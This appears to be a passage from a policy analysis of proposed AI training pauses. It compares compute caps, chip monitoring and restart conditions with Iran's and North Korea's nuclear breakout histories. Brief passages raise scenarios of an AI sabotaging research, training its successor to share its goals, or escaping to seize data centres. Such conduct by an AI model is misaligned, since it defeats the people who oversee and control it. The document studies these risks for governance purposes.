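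A hidden site is harder to deal with because an inspection can be delayed or blocked. A government that asked another for an explanation might wait five days, then 24 hours more for access once the Executive Council called an inspection. In those six days, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, five times the cap. The Council also needs consensus to order an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as the draft encourages, and decide alone whether to act.

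A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The draft routinely requires the removal of dormant hardware only in this case, and a government that planned to restart training would have little reason to leave this way. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

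### Why other proposals set higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. The four are MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and the plan for a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). In the table, "regulated" means that an activity requires a licence or monitoring. The last column gives the time that hardware running at exactly the regulated speed limit would take to reach the training ban's threshold.

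| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | No limit | No limit | No limit | Not applicable |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{19}$ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | $10^{17}$ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 317 years |
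| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | $10^{18}$ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 32 years |

Al Ramiah and colleagues may not have meant $10^{25}$ as a ban. They give it as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a threshold for review than a cap. But their plan is meant to prevent training above some threshold, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the table may reflect what they intended.

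MIRI's ban starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousand times lower than the ban at $10^{27}$, mainly because MIRI wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier. The other two proposals would allow models far larger than 2025's near-frontier systems, under licence. A training run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about the size of gpt-oss-120B's, would be illegal under MIRI's draft but below the licensing threshold in both of the others. MIRI intends its lower limit as a precaution against superintelligence rather than a way to freeze AI where it is.

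If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of a thousand in about six years, or in about two and a half if the yearly gain is sixteenfold. To keep up, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise thresholds regularly and lower them when tests show that a model has matched earlier performance with less compute. This could work if the experts act quickly and dangerous capabilities do not first appear in a model below the threshold.

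Higher limits are easier to enforce. A violator with hardware just below Aguirre's regulated speed would need 32 years to reach the amount of training compute he would ban, so hidden clusters of that size hardly matter. Far fewer undetected chips would be enough to break MIRI's low cap. This helps explain why, of the eight proposals, only the one by Scher and colleagues would gather existing chips into monitored facilities.

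The proposals also differ on post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, regardless of the compute used. That would cover the low-compute improvements that MIRI's limits allow, but regulators would have to judge which modifications increased capabilities.

### Objections and replies

The agreement would mean giving up the benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with the loss of America's lead and losses for industry and investors. They argue that people could keep using today's models, and that the technical body could authorise larger training runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. This would protect existing and specialised uses, but not the advances that a better general-purpose model might bring.

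MIRI argues for a long halt by comparing risks. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and MIRI argues that no other industry would be allowed to take such a risk. It says a shorter pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts roughly that estimate and expects a halt to remove most of the danger. It is weaker for someone who thinks a long halt would mostly shift development to secret projects, and MIRI acknowledges that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of secret development against ending the agreement.

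Inspection would also be intrusive. Developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and governments would keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors could not take data away, and that military and intelligence sites could have less invasive checks. They note that American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. They also argue that, without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a greater threat to freedom.

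The precedents show that governments can inspect sensitive sites, but nuclear plants are few and large, while thousands of organisations could afford a training run costing ten thousand dollars. The comparison with superintelligence also does not show that governments would use their new powers only for the treaty's purpose. MIRI suggests shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but most of the details would have to be worked out later.

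The most serious practical objection is that many clusters would be too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that nobody could fully rule out larger hidden sites. On MIRI's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in just over a day and $10^{26}$ in about four months. Rahman's calculations suggest that two small sites with $1.6 million of hardware could also reach the cap, though far more slowly.

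Scher and colleagues reply that governments could require owners to report their chips, trace sales records and protect whistleblowers. They consider 16 H100s a compromise, since a lower limit would be even harder to enforce, though they might reduce it to eight if necessary. They also rely on the research ban to keep small runs harmless. These measures would probably deter most companies and private groups. But a government hiding its own project could interfere with domestic reporting and sales records, and with a cluster of 10,000 chips it could exceed the cap a hundredfold before a four-month search ended.

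## The AI Futures Project's plans: compute shares and a pause with a restart date

MIRI's draft limits how much computing a developer may use in a single training run. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, would instead limit how a developer divides its computing between customers and research. The group has published two plans. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, proposes rules that the US government could impose alone. The group calls these rules tentative. It drafted them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to slow development.

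### Floors for customers and safety research

Under the main proposal, a frontier company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing to run models for outside customers. At least 25 per cent would have to go to safety research that the company publishes, or to safety non-profits. The company could use the remaining 5 per cent to improve its models.

Because these are shares, the amount of training they allow depends on how many chips the company has. For a company with a million H100s, 5 per cent is 50,000, enough for a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in about two months at 40 per cent utilisation. If the company doubled its chips, the same run would take half as long. The group therefore wants the government to measure what the models can do and adjust the floors accordingly.

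Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check the customer floor by confirming that the work a company reports as serving customers really does so. A company could get around the floor by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and return it, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The group would ban both and have auditors enforce the bans. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

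The safety floor is harder to check because much research improves both safety and capability, so auditors would mainly check that the company had published its code and results. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors would benefit from the published work, which the company had paid for.

Companies might, however, keep their best methods out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful. The group suggests starting with a floor of 5 per cent and letting companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The government could raise the floor to 25 per cent once the arrangement worked. Even then, the group assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of the company's computing would, doubling the effective share for improving models to 10 per cent.

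### The nine-month rule

An alternative to the customer floor would let companies use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get a new model before the company's researchers could use it.

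The rule has more effect the faster AI speeds up its own development, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one. People who doubt this speedup will happen can accept the rule and expect to lose little.

Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

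The rule's restriction runs out during a long halt. If a company finishes a powerful model in January and then stops training, it can use that model for research from October, nine months later. It could then restart training with help from its best model. A fixed limit on capability would not expire, but the group thinks a permanent limit would be feasible within one country only if it were fairly high.

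### Pausing through the customer floor

If the government raised the customer floor to 100 per cent, companies could run existing models for customers but could not train new ones. Any chips without customers would have to stand idle. The group proposes this as a stopgap that the government could introduce with almost no preparation and that would let companies keep earning revenue.

Under a full customer floor, unlike a limit on training runs, a company would be in violation as soon as it moved any chips back to training. Auditors might therefore notice a restart within days, long before the run reached $10^{26}$ FLOP. But the chips would still be installed, powered and in daily use, so the floor would do little to slow the restart.

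The AI Futures Project concedes two main loopholes. Companies could generate training data before the pause and store it, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models with less compute. A company that resumed training would then already have data for its next model, and could run more attempts during reinforcement learning on the same chips.

The United States could not pause alone for long without losing its lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. If American companies needed three months to restart, they would have to begin by the ninth month to keep their lead. The one-year figure is the group's judgement, and the group gives no calculation to support it.

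The group's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 per cent a month. Because the estimates cover a future period, they could include the chance that a paused company restarts training, which none of the compute shares measures.

But a monthly limit caps total risk only if the number of months is also limited. Three companies, each at 1 per cent a month, would reach a combined risk of 40 per cent, the total in the group's example, in about 17 months. If the rule stretched development to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent to keep the same total. The group also admits that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it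 disliked.

### Plan A's declared chips

Plan A includes China from the start, so the pause can last for years. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would make chip manufacturers sell only to licensed customers and would trace existing chips through sales records. They would then move nearly all chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", and each side could inspect the other's.

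MIRI's draft would ban new training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but Plan A lets companies train larger models from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They stop raising it in about 2035, when it allows systems roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans. Companies run millions or billions of copies of these systems in guarded data centres, partly to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and development resumes in 2040.

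The chips are therefore busy throughout the pause, and inspectors must make sure that nobody uses them to train a stronger model. According to a United Nations brief (2025), inspectors can verify the division of computing between training and inference now or in the near future. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the chips, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the work on isolated machines. If the approved model produces the same output from the same input, the chips were probably doing what the operator declared.

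Plan A would also slow the connections between racks of chips, as MIRI's draft suggests, to make data centres poorly suited to training. Engineers would remove the fast network that racks use to exchange updates and limit the speed of the remaining connections. If a rack could send 10 megabytes per second, sending an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours. Distributed training methods would reduce the delay, but by one rough outside estimate, training would still run about ten times slower than normal. To resume training at full speed, an operator would have to reinstall the network, which would delay the restart and be hard to hide from inspectors.

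Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its chips if an agreement came before the technology was ready. Plan A's safeguard against a compute overhang is "mutually assured compute destruction", which, as the name suggests, would let each side destroy the other's computing if the deal broke down.

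### How much a country could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors could trace most of the rest through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

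In the branch of the scenario with a secret Chinese project, that project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research and development. That total is consistent with the AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, which projects 100 million by December 2027 and growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, giving 225 million a year later. The two figures are not independent, since both are forecasts from the same group.

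The hidden 500,000 chips are only 0.25 per cent of the world total. They would be 1.5 per cent of China's chips if China had 33 million, or a sixth of the world's. A sixth is somewhat high but plausible. Estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that China had about two million H100-equivalents out of roughly 18 million, or a ninth.

Evidence from smuggling makes 98.5 per cent look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is larger than the hidden project in Plan A. Smugglers use false records, so tracing sales would work worst for these chips. The Chinese government could probably find many of them, but in this scenario it would have a reason not to. However, the smuggled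 chips would be only about 2 per cent of a Chinese stock of 33 million, and many would be worn out by 2030.

A hidden project with 500,000 H100s would be slow only in comparison with the open projects of 2029, and it would be huge by the standards of earlier thresholds. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in six days and nearly a hundred times GPT-5's estimated training compute in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

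Some readers asked why a hidden project would need over ten years to reach superintelligence, when an open race would have been about a year away from it when the agreement began. The AI Futures Project answered that the hidden project would have 200 times less computing power than the 100 million H100-equivalents used for research. The next table gives illustrative estimates of how long the hidden project would need for work that would take the open projects one year. The group's own model is more detailed.

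| If the speed of progress depends on | One year of open work would take |
|---|---|
| Computing in direct proportion | 200 years |
| The square root of computing | 14 years |
| The cube root of computing | 6 years |

An estimate of somewhat more than a decade is therefore consistent with the square root. If computing power mattered less than the square root implies, a hidden project might succeed before 2040. It would also go faster if it could copy better algorithms, which Plan A makes easier by requiring AI companies to publish their research. To limit this, Plan A has the open projects improve their models mainly with more computing power, so that there is less to copy.

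They also expect better detection by 2040, including reliable lie detectors, and think that inspectors would probably find a project of this size. The project would need 50 sites if each held 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes much harder for sites below about that size.

Training on ordinary phones and computers is a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. No government could use that many in secret.

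### Why not dismantle the chip supply?

Some readers thought that governments willing to adopt Plan A could go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories need. This would be one version of the AI Futures Project's Plan S, a shutdown lasting decades.

The group's main objection concerns hidden projects. A secret project with 100,000 chips gives a country little advantage if the world has hundreds of millions, but it could be the most powerful in the world if everyone else has destroyed theirs. In the group's example, set in 2040, negotiations about restarting AI have dragged on without result, while a secret team has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and is only a few years from automating AI research.

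The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect any agreement to last forever. Alexander cites as a precedent the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. If a shutdown ended with nothing achieved, the race would resume where it had stopped. Plan A is meant to finish the safety work before that happens, while gaining the economic benefits of advanced AI. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready.

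Critics have answered the argument about hidden projects in several ways:

- Governments that had destroyed their own chip factories would take the danger very seriously. They would spy on each other and would probably bomb a secret project if they found one. One critic put the chance of discovery at over 70 per cent.
- AI chips mostly fail after about five years, and without factories a secret project could not replace them.
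- A secretly built AI would have less to work with. Under Plan A it could take over huge data centres and a large robot industry, whereas after a dismantling it would first have to build them in full view.

The reply to the first point was that each country could still gain power by cheating, however dangerous it thought AI was. The point about failing chips is strong, but it also helps Plan A, where inspectors would watch the factories and a hidden project would struggle to replace its chips. The third point is the most damaging to Plan A, because a hidden project's AI, if it escaped, could use the same plentiful computing that makes the project small by comparison.

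One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan focused too much on chips and too little on algorithms. He expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he would restrict what they may share. The group replied that such restrictions would harm public debate about which systems are safe. Another reader preferred to restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The group has not ruled out a longer shutdown, and says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

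### Who decides that training may resume

Alexander says that development resumes in 2040 mainly for the sake of the story, and that the world should wait until 2100 if AI systems advised it. The real condition for resuming is confidence that advanced AI is safe. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments decide when to resume, with advice from AI systems whose reliability is in doubt. The plan's safeguards are to confine those systems and have AI from other companies and countries monitor them. Gan also uses an economic model to test formally how long a pause can usefully last.

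Finke looks for a condition that governments could write into a treaty. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys contains a test for whether its purpose has been achieved. They mainly set rules for withdrawal, and only some, such as the START nuclear treaty, also set a duration. He grades possible conditions by how accurately they reflect a fall in risk, how easily the parties could verify them, and how much freedom they leave each country. He gives accuracy the most weight.

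| Condition for resuming | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

A fixed date for ending the limits is simple, but developers could order chips, store data and assemble a team in advance, then start training as soon as the limits end. The condition could instead be a record without incidents, but that is weak evidence about models that nobody has built yet, and anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident.

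Progress in safety scores best, but somebody would have to define it. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe, or to judge whether researchers had solved a list of agreed problems. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The same system could have passed or failed a treaty's test, depending on who was allowed to take part.

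He recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose the test, which would need the member countries' approval. If they could not agree on a test, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Requiring their approval keeps the organisation from imposing conditions that are too strict or too lax, but the arrangement favours a country that wants to resume. That country could reject every proposed test, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire. If the limits instead continued until everyone accepted a test, a single country could block a restart indefinitely, and fewer countries would be willing to sign.

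Finke would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a frontier run and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that country.

The notice period is long enough if a rival still has to build data centres, but too short if a departing member already has them. With 100,000 H100s, that member could complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP run in the first month of its notice if inspectors left when it announced its withdrawal. The notice would protect the other members only if the limits and inspections stayed in force until the last day. Even then, the other members would have four months to prepare for a rival that could begin training the next day.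 MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring a departing country to give up or disable its chips during a year's notice.

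## Nuclear precedents: Iran's one-year margin and the restart at Yongbyon

Arms-control negotiators have long had to judge how quickly a country could resume work it had agreed to stop. In 2015 Iran accepted limits that American officials had designed to keep it a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. North Korea disabled much of its nuclear site at Yongbyon in 2007 and 2008, and had apparently restarted the reactor there by autumn 2013. The September 2026 essay that proposes defining an AI pause by breakout time uses the Iranian agreement as its model.

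### Turning a year into limits on inputs

Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, from under 1 per cent in natural uranium to about 90 per cent in weapons-grade material. Iran's breakout time is the time it would need to make enough of this material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms as the standard amount, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

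JINSA (2022), an American advocacy group, lists four factors that determine breakout time: the size of the uranium stockpile, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges and their efficiency. Roughly, they combine like this:

$$T = \frac{W}{N \cdot e}$$

$W$ is the enrichment work still to do, $N$ the number of centrifuges, and $e$ the work each one does per month. A larger or more highly enriched stockpile reduces $W$. The hardware formula for training compute has the same form when solved for time, since a run of $C$ FLOP lasts $C/(N \cdot H \cdot U)$ seconds.

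A country that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has already done about 90 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade. Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium at that level, nearly enough for a bomb if enriched further, and was running more than 10,000 centrifuges. The Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put Iran's breakout time without a final agreement at two to three months.

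American negotiators had instructions to extend this to a year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could loosen one limit if they tightened another, for example by allowing more uranium but fewer centrifuges. The final agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, set three main limits:

- Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its oldest and least efficient type. It had nearly 20,000 centrifuges before the deal.
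- It could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent for 15 years.
- It could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium at that level, also for 15 years.

The Washington Institute, a think tank, cites 1,750 kilograms of low-enriched uranium as the amount needed for one bomb, while the Arms Control Association treats about 1,100 as more than enough. Iran was permitted only 300 kilograms, so it would have had to make most of the material from natural uranium.

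During the negotiations, the Washington Institute calculated that 6,500 IR-1s would need about nine months starting from natural uranium, or seven to eight months with a stock of 500 kilograms. Scaling those times to 5,060 machines gives roughly 11.6 months and 9 to 10.3 months. With 300 kilograms, it would take ten or eleven months. On these assumptions, the official estimate of one year was slightly too long.

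The year was meant to give other countries time to respond. JINSA thinks a breakout time below two months could make it hard for the United States and its partners to detect and stop a dash for a bomb. A year left a wide margin, but only while the limits lasted. President Obama told NPR (2015) that after 15 years, as provisions expired, breakout time would shrink to "a matter of months".

### The centrifuges in Hall B

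Under the agreement's nuclear annex, published as *Annex I* by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), Iran could store its surplus centrifuges rather than destroy them. It moved them to Hall B of its enrichment plant at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. It also had to remove pipework, valves and electrical equipment. It could take IR-1 centrifuges from storage only to replace broken ones, one for one.

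The negotiators did require permanent damage elsewhere. Iran had to fill the openings in the core vessel of an unfinished reactor with concrete and inject epoxy resin into the pipes of one group of centrifuges. But it had long refused to destroy its surplus centrifuges, according to *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critique from the American think tank FPRI. The critique objected that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would leave them in storage for a year after expelling inspectors.

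Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* answered a similar objection from another critic. It agreed that Iran would try to use the stored machines, but argued that installing, balancing and spinning thousands of centrifuges would take considerable time. The strength of the objection depends on how long. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear agency, warned that Iran could do it in 45 days, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers this plausible.

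Suppose Iran ran its 5,060 centrifuges while reinstalling others, and after $t$ months had 15,000 IR-1s in operation. If the original 5,060 would have needed 12 months alone, the total time is

$$T = t + (12 - t) \cdot \frac{5{,}060}{15{,}000}$$

Breakout would take about five months if Iran reinstalled its stored centrifuges in 45 days, and eight months if reinstallation took six. The one-year margin therefore depended on those centrifuges staying out of use for nearly the whole year.

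Even five months would have been longer than the two months that worry JINSA. The IAEA would also have immediately seen Iran unpacking the machines, as Dissent's *The Iran Deal Explained* points out. That made monitored storage a reasonable compromise, although the one-year figure overstated the protection it gave.

### How the year shrank

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in May 2019. The table shows how estimates of its breakout time changed. The estimate for February 2020 is unofficial. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard, gives it as a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

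| Date | Iran's programme | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim deal | More than 10,000 IR-1s running, 200 kg at 20 per cent | 2–3 months |
| January 2019 | Within the agreement's limits | About 12 months, according to the US Director of National Intelligence |
| February 2020 | Limits exceeded since May 2019 | 3.8 months |
| June 2020 | More than 6,100 IR-1s, several hundred advanced machines, 1,088 kg at 2 to 4.5 per cent | 3–6 months |

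Iran's breakout time fell by at least half in 13 months, although Iran had increased its number of working IR-1 centrifuges by only about a fifth. That increase alone would have cut the time from 12 months to ten, so most of the fall must have come from the larger stockpile and the advanced centrifuges. The comparable AI assets are a developer's existing models and its newer chips. Both could shorten breakout even if the number of chips barely changed.

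Better machines can also make an old limit obsolete. In *Coming Up Short*, the blogger strategicsimplicity calculates that Iran could break out in six or seven months even if it now gave up its entire uranium stock and took every centrifuge out of service. The calculation assumes that Iran still has advanced centrifuges to reinstall. This is one anonymous writer's estimate, but the same reasoning applies to a FLOP limit, which becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

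Iran's breaches were not an attempt to build a bomb quickly. Iran notified the IAEA in advance, and the State Department reported in 2020 that Iran was not doing work relevant to weapons development. The Arms Control Association stresses that breakout time measures capacity, not intent. Breakout time also excludes turning the uranium into a weapon, which former American officials think could take about another year.

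Another weakness is that the estimate assumes Iran would use its known sites. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Defense One notes that breakout using only secret sites would take much longer, but inspectors might miss its start.

### Disabling Yongbyon

North Korea has twice restarted its reactor at Yongbyon after a long halt. The reactor can make about six kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. The site also has a plant that makes the reactor's fuel and a reprocessing plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

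Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze all three but kept maintaining the reactor and the reprocessing plant. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, and the reactor was running again early in 2003. The fuel plant recovered much more slowly. *Disabling DPRK Nuclear Facilities* (Albright and Brannan, 2007) reports that North Korea had not maintained it, and that parts exposed to corrosive chemicals fell into disrepair after about a year.

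American officials wanted the next halt to be harder to reverse. They proposed "disablement", agreed steps that would slow a restart without demolishing the site. Some of their options were close to permanent, but North Korea wanted only temporary, non-destructive steps. By September 2007 the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, was aiming to delay a restart by about a year.

North Korea shut down its Yongbyon nuclear site in July 2007. Siegfried Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, visited the following February. In his *Report of Visit to the Democratic People's Republic of North Korea (DPRK)* (2008), he describes cut cooling pipes, a cooling tower stripped of its wooden interior, and furnaces and lathes taken out of the fuel plant. The North Koreans had kept the removed equipment in storage.

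Hecker estimated that North Korea could reverse all the disablement work at Yongbyon in 6 to 12 months. If it finished unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods and gave up its unused fuel, a restart would take 12 to 18 months. Fuel mattered most because North Korea had less than a quarter of a reactor load ready to use, and preparing the rest would take close to a year.

North Korea never finished the 11 steps on the American list. It stopped after 8 in August 2008, during a dispute over inspections. By then it had unloaded 4,740 fuel rods and had not agreed to make its unused fuel unusable.

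### How long the restart took

On 14 April 2009, North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending all cooperation, and inspectors left two days later, according to the IAEA (2009). The next table compares earlier estimates with what happened.

| Facility | Estimated restart time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant | A month or so after the equipment was back in place, or up to a few months | North Korea says it had processed 8,000 rods by the end of August 2009 |
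| Reactor | 6–12 months with partial disablement, 12–18 if completed | North Korea announced the restart on 2 April 2013, and steam appeared on 31 August |

Crail reports Hecker and Hill's estimates for the reprocessing plant in *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*. Workers had disabled only the plant's loading area, because the rest contained dangerous waste. The plant could use the fuel that had already been removed from the reactor and held enough plutonium for one or two weapons. If North Korea's claim is true, it therefore obtained new bomb material within about four and a half months of expelling inspectors, while the reactor stayed off.

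The reactor took about five months from announcement to steam, less than half of Hill's year. But nobody outside North Korea knows when the country decided to restart it, so the five months may leave out much of the preparation. IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) describes construction near the reactor from March 2013, and workers could have made fuel during the four years without inspectors. The six years between shutdown and steam are no better as an estimate, because North Korea may not have been trying to restart the reactor for most of that time.

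North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television in June 2008. In 2013 it connected the reactor to a new pump house that used river water instead of rebuilding the tower. The demolition delayed the restart only by the time this work took, and it made the restart harder to detect. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) explains that steam from the tower had been one of the signs that the reactor was operating. Without it, analysts had to look for steam from the generator building and hot water in the river. DW's *N Korea reactor may be operational* reports that in 2014 the IAEA still could not confirm that the reactor was fully operational.

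Yongbyon suggests two questions about a paused AI developer. The first is whether staff may keep the equipment in working order, since maintenance accounted for the difference between the reactor and the fuel plant in 2003. The second is whether the developer has a faster way to resume training than rebuilding what it gave up.

### Setting AI limits by breakout time

The September 2026 essay proposes limits on both models and chips to keep breakout time to at least two to three years. Breakout would end when an AI system could improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack on people. An overseeing authority could tighten the limits at any time.

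In the essay's example, the strongest permitted model is 20 per cent more powerful than its predecessor, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20 per cent more efficient. The authority should then consider ordering developers to delete the stronger model's weights and return to the older one. If someone instead released a powerful model for anyone to download, nobody could withdraw it, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each actor may hold.

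Deletion could begin with models already in use. The author thinks OpenAI's GPT-6 would greatly speed up AI research, and has a "gut instinct" that developers should delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author expects fully self-improving AI in one to two years at current rates. The best downloadable models trail the leaders by six to eight months, so going back to them would extend that to 18 to 32 months. Only the upper part of that range meets the two-year minimum, so chip limits would have to make up any shortfall. They might well do so, because current rates reflect a whole industry working openly with millions of chips.

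The author wants so long a margin because existing models help researchers build their successors. Going from 80 to 100 per cent of a dangerous capability should therefore take less time than going from 60 to 80. The size of the effect depends on how strongly progress feeds on itself. Suppose the step from 60 to 80 takes 12 months, and others need six months to detect a breach and respond:

| Speed of progress | Time from 80 to 100 per cent | Time to spare |
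|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 months | 6 months |
| Proportional to capability | 9.3 months | 3.3 months |
| Proportional to the square of capability | 7.2 months | 1.2 months |

A moderate speed-up removes most of the spare time, because a response still takes just as long. Gan's economic model formalizes how this window shrinks. The percentages here are only illustrative, since no scale measures how close a model is to a dangerous capability.

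The essay contrasts AI with uranium, where having half the material for a bomb does not make the other half quicker to produce. That is true of quantity, but enrichment also gets easier near the end, and only a tenth of the work remains once uranium reaches 20 per cent. Nuclear negotiators could allow for this because they knew how much work each level required, but AI negotiators would have to guess. That uncertainty is a better reason for a wide margin than the speed-up alone.

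### Where the analogy breaks down

Inspectors certified that Iran had cut its uranium stockpile by 98 per cent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They could account for the material because uranium, unlike a file of model weights, cannot be copied. A developer could delete every declared copy of its weights and keep another on a few hard drives, and inspectors would have no reliable way to rule this out.

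Copying also makes secret projects more dangerous. A hidden enrichment plant that could not draw on the declared stockpile would have to start from natural uranium, whereas a hidden cluster could start from a copy of the best permitted model while the original kept serving customers under inspection.

Even if a developer honestly deleted its model, the deletion might not delay it much. If it kept its code, data and 100,000 H100s, it could repeat a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about a month, plus time for preparation and post-training. Rivals who depend on copying the leader's model are more likely than the team that built it to fall back to the best downloadable models. To set that team back by years, an agreement would also have to restrict its chips.

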